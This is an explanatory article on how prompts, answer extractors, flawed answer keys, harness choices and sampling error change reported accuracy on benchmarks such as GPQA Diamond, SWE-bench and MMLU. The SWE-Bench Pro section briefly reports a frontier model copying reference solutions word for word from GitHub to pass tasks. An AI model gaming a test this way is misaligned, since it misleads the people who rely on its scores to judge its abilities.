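# How evaluation design changes the accuracy reported for AI models

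## What a reported accuracy figure is made of

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a way of marking them, that researchers use to compare AI models. Developers publish benchmark results when they release a model, and independent groups run many of the same tests. Both usually report the result as a single percentage called accuracy, which is the share of tasks the model got right. To produce this figure for a language model, an evaluator has to word each question, run the model, find the answer in its free-text reply and compare that answer with an answer key (also called the ground truth). Two careful evaluators can do each of these steps differently.

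GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, is a simple example of how an accuracy figure is produced. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the full GPQA benchmark has 448 multiple-choice questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. The Diamond subset contains the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most skilled non-experts got wrong. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average.

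### From one question to a percentage

Each record in the dataset holds a question, four options and the correct choice. A harness (the software that feeds a benchmark to a model, collects the output and marks it) first inserts the record into a template. OpenAI's simple-evals library puts an instruction before the question to think step by step and finish with a line giving the word "Answer" and a letter. A second OpenAI library puts the question first, followed by a request for only the letter. The research group Epoch AI looked at four popular libraries and found four different templates. The libraries' default temperatures also differed, ranging from 0 to 1.0. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each next word; at 0, it always chooses the most likely one.

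The model then writes its reply, perhaps several hundred words of chemistry ending in "Answer: C". This unedited text is the raw output. An extractor is the rule or program that finds the final answer in the raw output and reduces it to one letter. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) includes a simple extractor that searches from the last line upwards for an explicit "Answer:" followed by a letter. If it finds none, it looks for a line that consists of one letter, then for a line that begins with one, and finally for any A, B, C or D standing alone. That last step can select a letter that the model mentioned only to rule it out, which is then recorded as the model's answer.

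The harness gives each reply 1 if its letter matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't, then divides the total by the number of items. A model with 152 right out of 198 scores 76.8%, which a developer would publish as 77%. The evaluator also has to choose which items to count. If six of the replies had no readable letter and the evaluator dropped them instead of marking them wrong, the denominator would fall to 192 and the same model would score 79.2%.

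### The pipeline as a formula

Berriche and colleagues write the whole procedure as one nested expression:

S = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

| Letter | Stage | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| D | Dataset | The questions, and the answers that count as correct |
| P | Prompt specification | Template wording, worked examples, chat formatting |
| m | Model | The system under test |
| I | Inference | Temperature and similar settings, maximum length of a reply, strings that make generation stop |
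| E | Extraction and scoring | The extractor, the scoring rule, the denominator |
| A | Aggregation | How marks on questions and tasks combine into one figure |
| S | Score | The published number |

The formula is applied from the inside out, with each stage using the previous stage's output. The model appears only once, and every other letter on the right-hand side stands for decisions made by whoever built or ran the test, so two published scores for the same model can differ. A complete set of these decisions is called a configuration. In an audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks, Berriche and colleagues found single decisions that changed a model's score by more than 80 percentage points.

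### Marking again and running again

The nesting also determines how well an evaluator can isolate the effect of a choice. Extraction, scoring and aggregation happen after the model has finished writing, so anyone who kept the raw outputs can re-score them by changing the extractor and marking the same 198 replies again. If the score rises from 152 to 157 correct, the new extractor caused the whole increase, because nothing else changed.

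Changing the prompt or temperature affects the replies themselves, so the evaluator can't test the change on old replies and must run the model again, which is called re-generation. The new replies differ from the old ones both because the setting changed and because the model would have written something different anyway. If the model runs on a company's servers, the company may also have changed it without changing its public name. Berriche and colleagues therefore treat re-scoring as exact and describe re-generation as repeating a recorded set-up without guaranteeing identical text.

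Even re-scoring has two limits. It measures the effect of a scoring change exactly, but only for the outputs already collected, and a different batch might gain more or less from the same change. The result is also only as repeatable as the scoring method. A fixed text-matching rule scores the same output the same way every time, but many evaluation harnesses use a judge model, a second language model whose verdicts can vary.

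### Reliability and validity

A test is reliable if repeating the same procedure gives the same result, and valid if it measures what its users claim it measures. A score can be reliable without being valid. On Epoch AI's public results page, the model Yi-34B-Chat averages 15% on GPQA Diamond, well below the 25% expected from guessing. The average covers 16 runs, so it is fairly reliable. But the harness gives no credit for an answer outside the required "Answer:" format, and Epoch AI attributes the low score to poor formatting. The score is therefore nearly useless as a measure of scientific knowledge.

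*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic, to break validity into parts. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right number. A claim about reasoning holds only if the problems represent that kind of reasoning and the metric captures success on them, which the paper calls construct validity. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) pairs this with external validity, which is whether results under test conditions carry over to real use. That guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 53.4% came with some evidence of construct validity. Using uncertainty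 estimates or statistical tests to compare results is a part of reliability that needs little more than arithmetic, but only 16.0% of the benchmarks did so.

### How much of a score is chance

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a far larger pool of questions that its makers might have written. The score on the draw estimates the model's accuracy over the whole pool, and the standard error is the typical size of the miss. For questions marked right or wrong it is

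SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the score as a fraction and n the number of questions. A single mark of 0 or 1 has variance p(1 − p). Averaging n independent marks divides the variance by n, and the square root turns it back into the units of the score.

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a model that scores 77% has a standard error of √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or about 3 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, about 6 points, so it runs from 71% to 83%. Halving the interval's width would take four times as many questions, and narrowing it to one point either way would take roughly 6,800.

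Epoch AI ran gpt-oss, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, on GPQA Diamond under different prompts and temperatures, and the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. That six-point difference is not statistically significant. The standard errors of the lowest and highest scores are 3.1 and 2.8 points, which combine (as the root of the sum of their squares) to 4.2 points for the difference, so the gap would have to exceed about 8 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. Picking out the highest and lowest of several settings also exaggerates the contrast.

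That calculation slightly overstates the variation expected from chance, because every setting used the same 198 questions and so none could have had an easier set. Better evidence for the role of chance is that Epoch AI saw variation in the same range when it kept the implementation the same. Prompts may still have an effect, since the noise could hide a real difference of two or three points. Epoch AI also limits its reassurance to modern reasoning models on simple tests. With agents, the surrounding software, or scaffold, matters much more.

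### Why running the test again only helps so far

Two kinds of chance affect these figures. The model may answer the same question differently on another try, and the benchmark may happen to include more or fewer questions that the model can answer. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these prediction noise and data noise. Averaging over repeated runs reduces prediction noise but not data noise, because every run uses the same questions.

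Miller works through a case in which the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. The variance from the choice of questions is then 1/12, and the variance from generation is 1/6. Averaging K runs divides only the generation variance by K, so two runs remove a third of the total variance, four remove half, and no number of runs can remove more than two thirds. By the same arithmetic, the standard error on a 198-question benchmark is 3.6 points with one run and 2.2 with 16, and it never gets below about 2.1.

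Published figures show the same floor. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, yet the standard errors in its comparison of its own results with developers' claims are still between 2.0 and 3.2 points. GPT-5, which scored 84.5%, has a standard error of 2.2 points, compared with the 2.6 points the formula gives for a single run. Counting the 16 runs as 3,168 separate questions would understate GPT-5's standard error as 0.6 points. (The error bars on Epoch AI's main chart show one standard error each way, so a 95% interval is roughly twice as wide.)

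Setting the temperature to zero removes generation noise without repeated sampling, but Miller advises against it because it can increase the variance between questions. In a true-or-false version of the same example, a question the model got right 60% of the time becomes one it always gets right, and a 40% question becomes one it always gets wrong. The variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeating the questions can't reduce it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also warns that outputs can still vary at temperature zero, for instance because of how a provider batches requests.

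Whether the noise from the questions matters depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the specific questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on all questions like them. With enough runs, benchmark accuracy can be measured to any desired precision. In *New Report*, a summary of that work by NIST, the US standards agency, some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA Diamond but not in generalized accuracy. People who quote a GPQA score are usually making a claim about science questions in general, so they mean generalized accuracy.

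The simple formula has weak spots of its own, and most of them make the error bar too small:

- It fails on small tests and near the ends of the scale. In simulations by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, nominal 95% intervals on 100 questions contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and a model with every answer right gets an interval of zero width. They recommend the Wilson interval, a standard alternative, or a Bayesian one. For 77% on GPQA Diamond the Wilson interval is almost the same as the simple one, but for a perfect 198 it runs from 98.1% to 100%.
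- It assumes independent questions. DROP, a reading test, asks 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and when Miller allowed for this the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points.
- It leaves out variation from the evaluator's own choices, such as the prompt or the judge model. Messing (2026), whose result *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises, found that standard errors in typical pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

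The first of these now affects the top of the leaderboard. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page lists GPT-6 Astra first at 96.3% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 95.3%. The gap is two questions, and even the simple formula gives a standard error of 1.3 points at that level.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

Most readers want to know which of two models is better. Checking whether the models' separate intervals overlap wastes information when both answered the same questions. Wang compares this to exams. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, the second may have had an easier exam. The same ten-point gap is stronger evidence that the second student is better if both took the same exam.

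In a paired comparison the analyst subtracts one model's mark from the other's on each question and computes the standard error of those differences. Miller gives the result in terms of the two separate standard errors and r, the correlation between the models' marks:

SE(paired) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 · r · SE_A · SE_B)

The more the models agree on which questions are hard, the larger r becomes and the more noise the last term removes. Suppose model A gets 158 of the 198 GPQA questions right and model B gets 146, a lead of 6.1 points. Without pairing, the standard error of the lead is 4.2 points, so chance could easily explain the lead. Suppose also that A alone was right on 20 questions, B alone was right on 8, and both were right or both were wrong on the other 170. The paired standard error is then 2.6 points, and the lead is statistically significant. If A alone had been right on 40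 questions and B alone on 28, the totals would be the same, but the paired standard error would be 4.1 points, barely lower than without pairing.

In practice, the same questions tend to be hard for different models. On HumanEval, a programming test of 164 problems, Wang estimates that the smallest difference an unpaired comparison of single runs can detect between typical models is about 11 points. Pairing lowers this to 8, and pairing with averaging over repeated runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. Repeated runs help more here than with a single score, because pairing has already removed much of the noise from the questions and most of the remaining noise comes from variation between runs. Pairing requires both models' marks on each question, so a reader who has only two published percentages is left with the wider, unpaired error.

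## Where the correct answers come from, and how wrong keys change scores

The error bars in the previous section don't account for mistakes in the answer key. If the key gives B for a question whose correct answer is C, a model that answers C is marked wrong on every run, so neither repeated runs nor paired comparisons reveal the mistake. How often keys are wrong, and in what way, depends largely on where the answers came from.

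| Source of the answers | Example | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Experts write the question and the answer | GPQA, FrontierMath | Slips in working, a missing condition, a second defensible answer |
| Crowd workers pick a label | Judgements of which chat reply is better | Haste, and disagreement where no fact settles the matter |
| An official database | Records of known software vulnerabilities | The entry changes after the benchmark's makers copy it |
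| Tests harvested from a software project | SWE-bench | Tests that reject correct code or accept faulty code |
| Another model's answers | Clinical calculations worked out by GPT-4 | One mistake repeated over many items |
| Later real-world outcomes | Forecasting questions | Wording that leaves the outcome open to dispute |
| Machine-checked proofs | Theorems in the Lean language | A formal statement that differs from the intended one |

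Machine-checked proofs have the most dependable marking, because the checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. Someone still has to translate the problem into formal language, and the checker will accept a valid proof even if the translation is wrong. Questions about future events can be marked against what actually happens. No model can have memorised those answers, but the evaluator has to wait for them.

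Model-written keys need particular care. GPT-4 helped to produce the answers in MedCalc, a benchmark of clinical calculations, and *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes the resulting faults. GPT-4 apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin and extracted a physiologically impossible value. A script counted one part of a coma score twice, an error that can recur for every patient it scores. One question required a correction that didn't apply to the patient, so the best reply would have been to decline.

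Benchmarks also inherit wrong labels from source datasets that were copied without checking, as *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) found. Translation adds more errors, since a translated question can have a different correct answer from the original. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, describes an audit of the developers' Arabic test sets that removed 935 of the 15,675 items in a dialect version of MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

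### The arithmetic of a wrong key

Let a be a model's true accuracy, e the share of items with a wrong key, and m the share of those items on which the model happens to give the key's wrong answer. If wrong keys are no more common on hard questions than on easy ones, then

reported accuracy = a(1 − e) + e · m

If 6% of a test's answer keys are wrong, a model that is truly 95% accurate scores 0.95 × 0.94, or about 89%, assuming its answers never match a wrong key. On a four-option test, a model that answers incorrectly might match a wrong key by luck, but this adds only about a tenth of a percentage point.

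The damage matters more as models improve. With the same 6% of keys wrong:

| True accuracy | Reported accuracy | Share of the reported misses that were correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75.2% | 19% |
| 95% | 89.3% | 53% |
| 99% | 93.1% | 86% |

The weakest of these models' misses are usually real mistakes, but about six in seven of the best model's misses come from errors in the answer key. Anyone who studied the best model's misses would therefore mostly be studying the benchmark's errors.

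Wrong keys of this kind barely change the gap between models. The true four-point gap between the last two rows shrinks to 3.8 points. Rankings change when m differs between models, for instance because one has memorised the published answers. A score above 1 − e is a sign of memorisation. On a test with 6% of keys wrong, a model that scores 97% must have matched the wrong key on at least half of the faulty items.

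### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a model a bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and asks for a patch, a code change that fixes the bug. It then runs two sets of tests that the model never sees. One set comes from the developers' own fix and fails until the bug is gone. The other checks that the patch hasn't broken anything else. These tests are the answer key, but the developers wrote them to confirm their own fix, so a patch that solves the problem differently may fail.

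In one SWE-bench task, the bug report described a setting that the scikit-learn library ignored. To pass the tests, a model had to produce a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the project's developers had chosen in a later discussion that the model couldn't see. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove such tasks. The company had 93 Python developers review 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers per task, and dropped any task that at least one reviewer rated as having a severe problem. Reviewers objected to the tests in 61.1% of tasks and to the problem description in 38.3%. The screening removed 68.3% of tasks in all, and OpenAI kept 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified.

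GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, which explains some of the rise. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the screening had removed impossible tasks.

By early 2026 progress at the top had slowed, with the best score going from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether models or tasks caused the remaining failures, the company audited the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. The results appear in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026):

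- 35.5% had tests that enforced unstated details of the implementation. One test file imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the bug report, so a working patch that used another name crashed the tests.
- 18.8% had tests for extra behaviour that the description never requested. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, while its tests came from a change that had repaired three.
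- 5.1% had other faults.

Together these account for 82 of the 138 problems, or 59.4%. That rate doesn't apply to SWE-bench Verified as a whole, because the company chose these problems because of o3's failures on them, and unfair tests cause failures. Across all 500 tasks, at least 16.4% are flawed, since the audit didn't examine the other 362.

Auditing only failures also misses tasks that are too easy to pass. If a weak test accepts a patch that leaves the bug in place, the harness records a success and the task never enters the sample. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems in which an average of 7.8% of the patches that passed on SWE-bench Verified were wrong. Strengthening the tests can make them too strict, however. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that a project called SWE-ABS added tests that rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously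 passing patches. Before reporting that figure, the project had to revise or remove new tests on 53 of the 500 tasks because they required details of the reference fix.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, estimated how many tasks in the whole benchmark have overly strict tests. They gave every task description and its tests to two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and flagged a task only if both judged that some reasonable fix would fail. On tasks already known to be fair or unfair, this method caught 89% of the unfair ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. It flagged 117 of the benchmark's 500 tasks (23%). The rate was 85% among tasks that none of the 30 best submissions had solved and 5% among those that at least 90% of them had solved, so a sample of failed tasks can greatly overstate the rate for the whole benchmark.

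Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the flagged tests and re-scored 2,186 patches that had failed them, and 61% passed. Looser tests let more patches pass even when the original tests were fair, so for comparison Aggarwal and Hu also made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the patches that had failed those tests passed. Counting every newly passing patch as correct would add 33 to 60 solved tasks to each of the 30 submissions, raising scores by up to 12 percentage points and changing the rank of 28 submissions. The true effect is probably smaller, because some of those patches are wrong in the part that the loosened test no longer checks.

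A model can also pass an unfair test from memory. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that wasn't in the task description, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro.

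### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation five months later, after estimating that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken. These tasks are longer and come with more detailed instructions, and the best pass rate on them had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which OpenAI published in July 2026, reports a two-stage audit. An automated filter first read the instructions, tests and past attempts, and flagged 286 suspect tasks. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, then judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731). In a separate review, five software engineers checked each of the 286 tasks, and 249 were judged broken (34.1%).

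The faults fell into four main kinds:

- Overly strict tests enforce details that the instructions leave open.
- Underspecified instructions omit a requirement that the tests enforce and that a programmer couldn't reasonably infer.
- Low-coverage tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass.
- Misleading instructions contradict the tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives a case where the description called for one space and the hidden test expected two.

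This audit looked for weak tests as well as strict ones, so it could find tasks that were too easy. The engineers chose low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in only 4.1%, so the agents may have been worse at noticing it. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the first filter did not select.

A model that passes 80.3% of 731 tasks fails 144. If 30% of the tasks are broken, or about 219, then even if every failure fell on a broken task, the model still passed 75 broken tasks. It therefore passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Using the agents' lower count of broken tasks, the share is at least 28%, and using the engineers' higher count, it is at least 42%.

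Weak tests explain only part of this. Of the 249 tasks that the engineers considered broken, about 69 had low coverage as their main fault, which leaves about 180 broken for other reasons. The model had only 144 failures, so it passed at least 36 of those 180. It may have guessed what the tests required, or it may have seen the answer. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one frontier model copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks.

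Dan and colleagues, who work at the data company Scale AI and the developer Reflection AI, have since repaired the benchmark. They discarded 89 tasks, leaving 642, and made specific repairs to 391 of those. The discarded and repaired tasks make up 66% of the original set, but this figure is not comparable with the 30% above, because for 223 of the repaired tasks the only specific change was to grading files such as run scripts. Where the tests required something the instructions didn't mention, the team added it to the instructions and left the tests unchanged. A second engineer who had never seen the original task then had to solve it from the new text.

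On the repaired set, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of tasks, and the weakest of 11 systems solves 87.2%. The 27 tasks with repaired instructions include 18 that every system tried on the old version had failed, and all the frontier systems now solve 15 of the 27. Many of the old failures therefore came from missing information in the instructions. The new scores may be inflated, because the public fixes are older than the models, which could have learned them in training. Blocking the network doesn't remove that knowledge.

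### Error audits of question-and-answer benchmarks

The most cited error rate for MMLU is 6.49% of questions, from Gema and colleagues (2025), who re-annotated questions from all 57 subjects by hand. Some errors were copying mistakes, such as a source answer of B recorded as C. *Jais 3* notes that accounting for the errors can change model rankings in the worst-affected subjects. An older estimate for ten standard machine-learning test sets found an average error rate of at least 3.3%.

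Harder benchmarks have had far more errors. Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 difficult questions from many academic fields. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked every question using outside experts, repeated attempts by several models and a final ruling by their own experts. They found 668 questions sound as published, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The revisions include repairs to question wording and worked solutions, so 1,143 is not a count of wrong answers. On average, eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the new version, and 30 to 40 points higher on items where the original question or answer had been wrong.

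Other reviews of the same benchmark found lower rates. AI World reports that FutureHouse, a research organisation, found that published research contradicted about 30% of the official chemistry and biology answers, supported about 50% and left the rest open to interpretation. The benchmark's makers then ran their own check of biology, chemistry and health questions, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. These studies cover different subjects and define errors differently, so they don't establish a single error rate.

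The rate is so high partly because of how the benchmark's makers chose the questions. They accepted a question only if frontier models got it wrong, and told reviewers to spend no more than five minutes on each rationale. Suppose that experts submit 100 questions, five of them with a wrong key, and that the models can answer 90% of the other 95. The filter keeps about 9.5 of those 95 and all five with wrong keys, so the share of questions with wrong keys rises from 5% to 34%. Any benchmark built from questions that models fail has this problem, and it gets worse as models improve.

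FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, had a similar history. In a May 2026 notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page, Epoch AI reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed after human review, together 42% of the original 350. Scores rose for all models and rankings stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Claude Fable 5 reached 87% on the main set. Only 12 of the problems are public, so outsiders can't check most of the corrections.

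The evidence for GPQA is weaker. 0dev's *Audit of Major LLM Benchmarks Reveals 12% of Questions Were Broken*, an anonymous summary of someone else's audit, reports that up to 12% of questions were broken across GPQA and two other benchmarks, and attributes an apparent ceiling of 92% to 93% on GPQA Diamond to bad questions. Later scores have passed that ceiling. The top model on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page has 95.45%, or 189 of 198, so at most nine of its answers can differ from the key. More than nine keys could be wrong only if the model gave the same wrong answer as the key on some questions.

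### How to audit a key

The main difficulty is deciding which items to check, because experts can rarely check thousands. Disagreement between strong models and the key is an easy way to find suspect items, but it is weak evidence that the key is wrong. In the cybersecurity audit by Berriche and colleagues, most models disagreed with the key on 1,140 questions. An automated verifier that searched for evidence checked 998 of these and confirmed only 238 key errors, or 23.8%. In 653 cases the key was right and the models were wrong, and the verifier reached neither verdict on the remaining 107. The 23.8% is the share of checked flags that were correct. The error rate of the benchmarks as a whole would be far lower if unflagged questions are mostly sound.

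*From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical question answering, has a better design. Its auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, judged 612 questions: 445 on which four leading models disagreed, 107 that all twelve tested models missed, and 60 chosen at random from those all twelve got right. The study withheld each question's group and the models' answers from the auditor. The auditor flagged 136 questions, and a second reviewer, told to defend the published key, rejected 11 of the flags. The remaining 125 are 20% of the questions checked, close to the cybersecurity figure. Clinicians had not yet reviewed the flags.

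Combining the sound parts of these audits gives the following procedure.

1. Collect every item on which strong models from several developers disagree with the key, and add a random sample of items that they all got right. *Jais 3* used only items that at least one model failed and acknowledges that faults in the others go undetected.
2. Hide the models' answers, and the reason for each item's selection, from the reviewers. Have them answer the question themselves before they see the key.
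3. Verify against something other than opinion, such as the textbook or the dated database entry. For software, run the code. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), the auditors declared a test unfair only after it had rejected an actual alternative patch that they considered reasonable.
4. Give each flag to a second reviewer who argues for the published key, and keep "uncertain" as a separate label.
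5. Re-score every model from its stored outputs, re-generate the replies to any reworded questions, and report the old and new scores together.
6. Publish the label and the reason for each item. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI published the findings of its two SWE-bench audits without the labels for individual tasks, so nobody else can re-score with them.

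The random sample in the first step lets reviewers estimate an error rate as well as list faults. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, models dispute 150 of them, and reviewers find that 36 of those have wrong keys, so at least 3.6% of all the keys are wrong. If reviewers also check a random 100 of the 850 undisputed items and find two wrong keys, that suggests about 17 wrong keys among the 850, for a total of 53, or 5.3%. This estimate is rough because the sample is small, and the 95% interval for the overall rate runs from about 4% to 10%.

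### Whether corrections favour the models that helped

Most of the recent audits use models to find suspect keys, and some use them to decide the right answer. The corrected benchmark may then favour those models.

Correcting an answer key can favor one model simply because of which questions are reviewed. Suppose auditors review only the questions that model A was marked wrong on. If they find that A was right, A gains a mark. On another question, A may have made the same mistake as the key while model B answered correctly, but nobody reviews that question, so B stays marked wrong. Such an audit can raise A's score but never lower it. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected set of questions about long documents, has this weakness because its corrections came from questions that one system answered confidently but got no marks for. It limits the harm by changing a key only when the key could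 be proved wrong, and leaves about 95 disputed entries unchanged.

The errors found in an answer key also depend on the auditor, especially where the key records human preferences. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 errors in a test set of human judgements about chat replies. At least one of two other models agreed on 118 of them, and both agreed on only 38. A benchmark corrected by Gemini alone would therefore differ considerably from one corrected only where all three models agreed.

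However, the measured effect on rankings has often been small. In *From Small to Large*, removing the 125 flagged questions raised all twelve models' scores by two to three points, so no model gained more than about a point relative to another. The only change in order was between two models that had been tied. FrontierMath's rankings also held. SWE-bench Verified is an exception, and *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites another, an audit of database-query tasks in which corrections changed the ranking of methods.

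Leaving a wrong key in place also favours some models, because it gives marks to those that memorised it or make the same mistake. The objection is a good reason to require evidence that doesn't depend on any model's judgement, but it is much weaker against a correction backed by a database entry or a failed test run. Where such evidence is missing, an evaluator who has item labels can re-score without the corrections that relied on a given developer's models, and if that developer's lead disappears, those corrections produced it.

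## Running question-and-answer tests through a shared harness

Even with a correct answer key, a score depends on the software that runs the test. In 2023, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, ran a public ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard. Users noticed that Meta's LLaMA model scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares three programs that run MMLU: the original code from the benchmark's makers, Stanford's HELM, and the Language Model Evaluation Harness from the non-profit lab EleutherAI, which the leaderboard used.

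| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness (early 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

LLaMA-65B led Falcon-40B by 7.8 points with the original code but trailed it by 3.9 points with the EleutherAI harness. The prompts were almost identical, except that HELM and the EleutherAI harness put "Question:" before the question, and the EleutherAI harness also added "Choices:" and left out the opening line that names the subject. The programs differed more in how they determined the model's answer. Contributors soon changed the EleutherAI harness to match the original code, so these scores are out of date, but the same causes still produce large gaps.

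When an evaluator runs every model through a shared harness with the same settings, differences in settings can't cause a gap between two models' scores, though one model may still score higher because the settings suit it better.

### Two ways of reading a multiple-choice answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A harness can compare those probabilities or grade a reply that the model writes.

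Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, describe the first method as the EleutherAI harness, which they maintain, carries it out:

1. The harness builds the prompt, x, which usually ends with "Answer:".
2. It attaches one of the possible answers, y, to the end of the prompt and passes the whole string through the model.
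3. It looks up the probability that the model gave to each token of that answer, given everything before it.
4. It adds the logarithms of these probabilities: log P(y | x) = Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁).
5. It does the same for the other options and records the one with the highest total as the model's answer.

The code compares the probabilities the model assigns to the attached answers, so the model never writes anything. The main difference in 2023 was the form of those answers. The original code used only the four letters, while the EleutherAI harness used each letter followed by the full text of the option.

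Scoring full answers also involves choosing whether to adjust for length, because each additional token adds a negative logarithm and lowers the total. Suppose a three-token answer has a probability of 0.5 at every token and a six-token answer has 0.6. The short answer scores higher, with an overall probability of 0.125 against 0.047, even though each token of the long answer is more probable. Dividing each total by the number of tokens reverses the result. The EleutherAI harness can also divide by length in bytes, or subtract the score that the answer gets without the question.

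The second method takes the text that the model writes:

1. The harness sends the prompt, and the model writes one token after another.
2. Writing ends when the model produces its own end marker, when it produces a stop sequence (a string that the evaluator has chosen as a signal to stop), or when it reaches the length limit.
3. An extractor finds the answer in the text, and the harness compares it with the key.

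HELM used a very short version of this method in 2023, in which the model's most likely next token had to be the right letter. Hugging Face gives the example of a model that ranks the right letter above the other three, but whose most likely next token is "Zygote". The original code marks this answer correct, while HELM marks it wrong.

Comparing probabilities always produces a valid answer, which can inflate the score of a weak model that would have written something irrelevant. It also leaves no room for reasoning before the answer, and the services for many closed models don't provide the probabilities. In the cybersecurity audit, Berriche and colleagues could use this method on only eight of their ten models. Marking written text works with any model and is closer to ordinary use, but the score depends on the length limit, the stop sequence and the extractor.

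### When the method and the prompt don't fit

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested one set of weights, recorded as Qwen3-14B, on 1,000 MMLU questions in four ways. In two of them, Verma put the question in the model's chat template, which marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, and graded the model's written answers. The model scored 77.2% with no worked examples and 75.2% with five. In a third, Verma used plain text with five examples and compared the probabilities of the answer options, and the model scored 75.8%. Each of these scores has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the differences between them could be due to chance.

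The fourth configuration scored 21.1%, which is worse than guessing. It combined the chat template with probability scoring, using the probabilities of A, B, C and D at the first position of the reply. But a chat model may not start its reply with the letter. If it is about to write "The correct answer is", those probabilities reveal little about which option it would choose. The weights and questions hadn't changed, so the low score isn't evidence that the model lacked the knowledge.

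The size of this problem varies between models. Verma repeated the comparison between written answers and probabilities and found a gap of 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B but only 1.6 points for Mistral-7B. A correction worked out on one model therefore can't be applied to another. The experiments don't establish why the gaps differ.

Even the direction of the gap can differ. On RedSage-Bench, a test of cybersecurity knowledge, Berriche and colleagues scored two open-weight models by both methods:

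| Model | Written answers | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 45.7% | 86.6% |
| Qwen3.6 | 85.9% | 59.2% |

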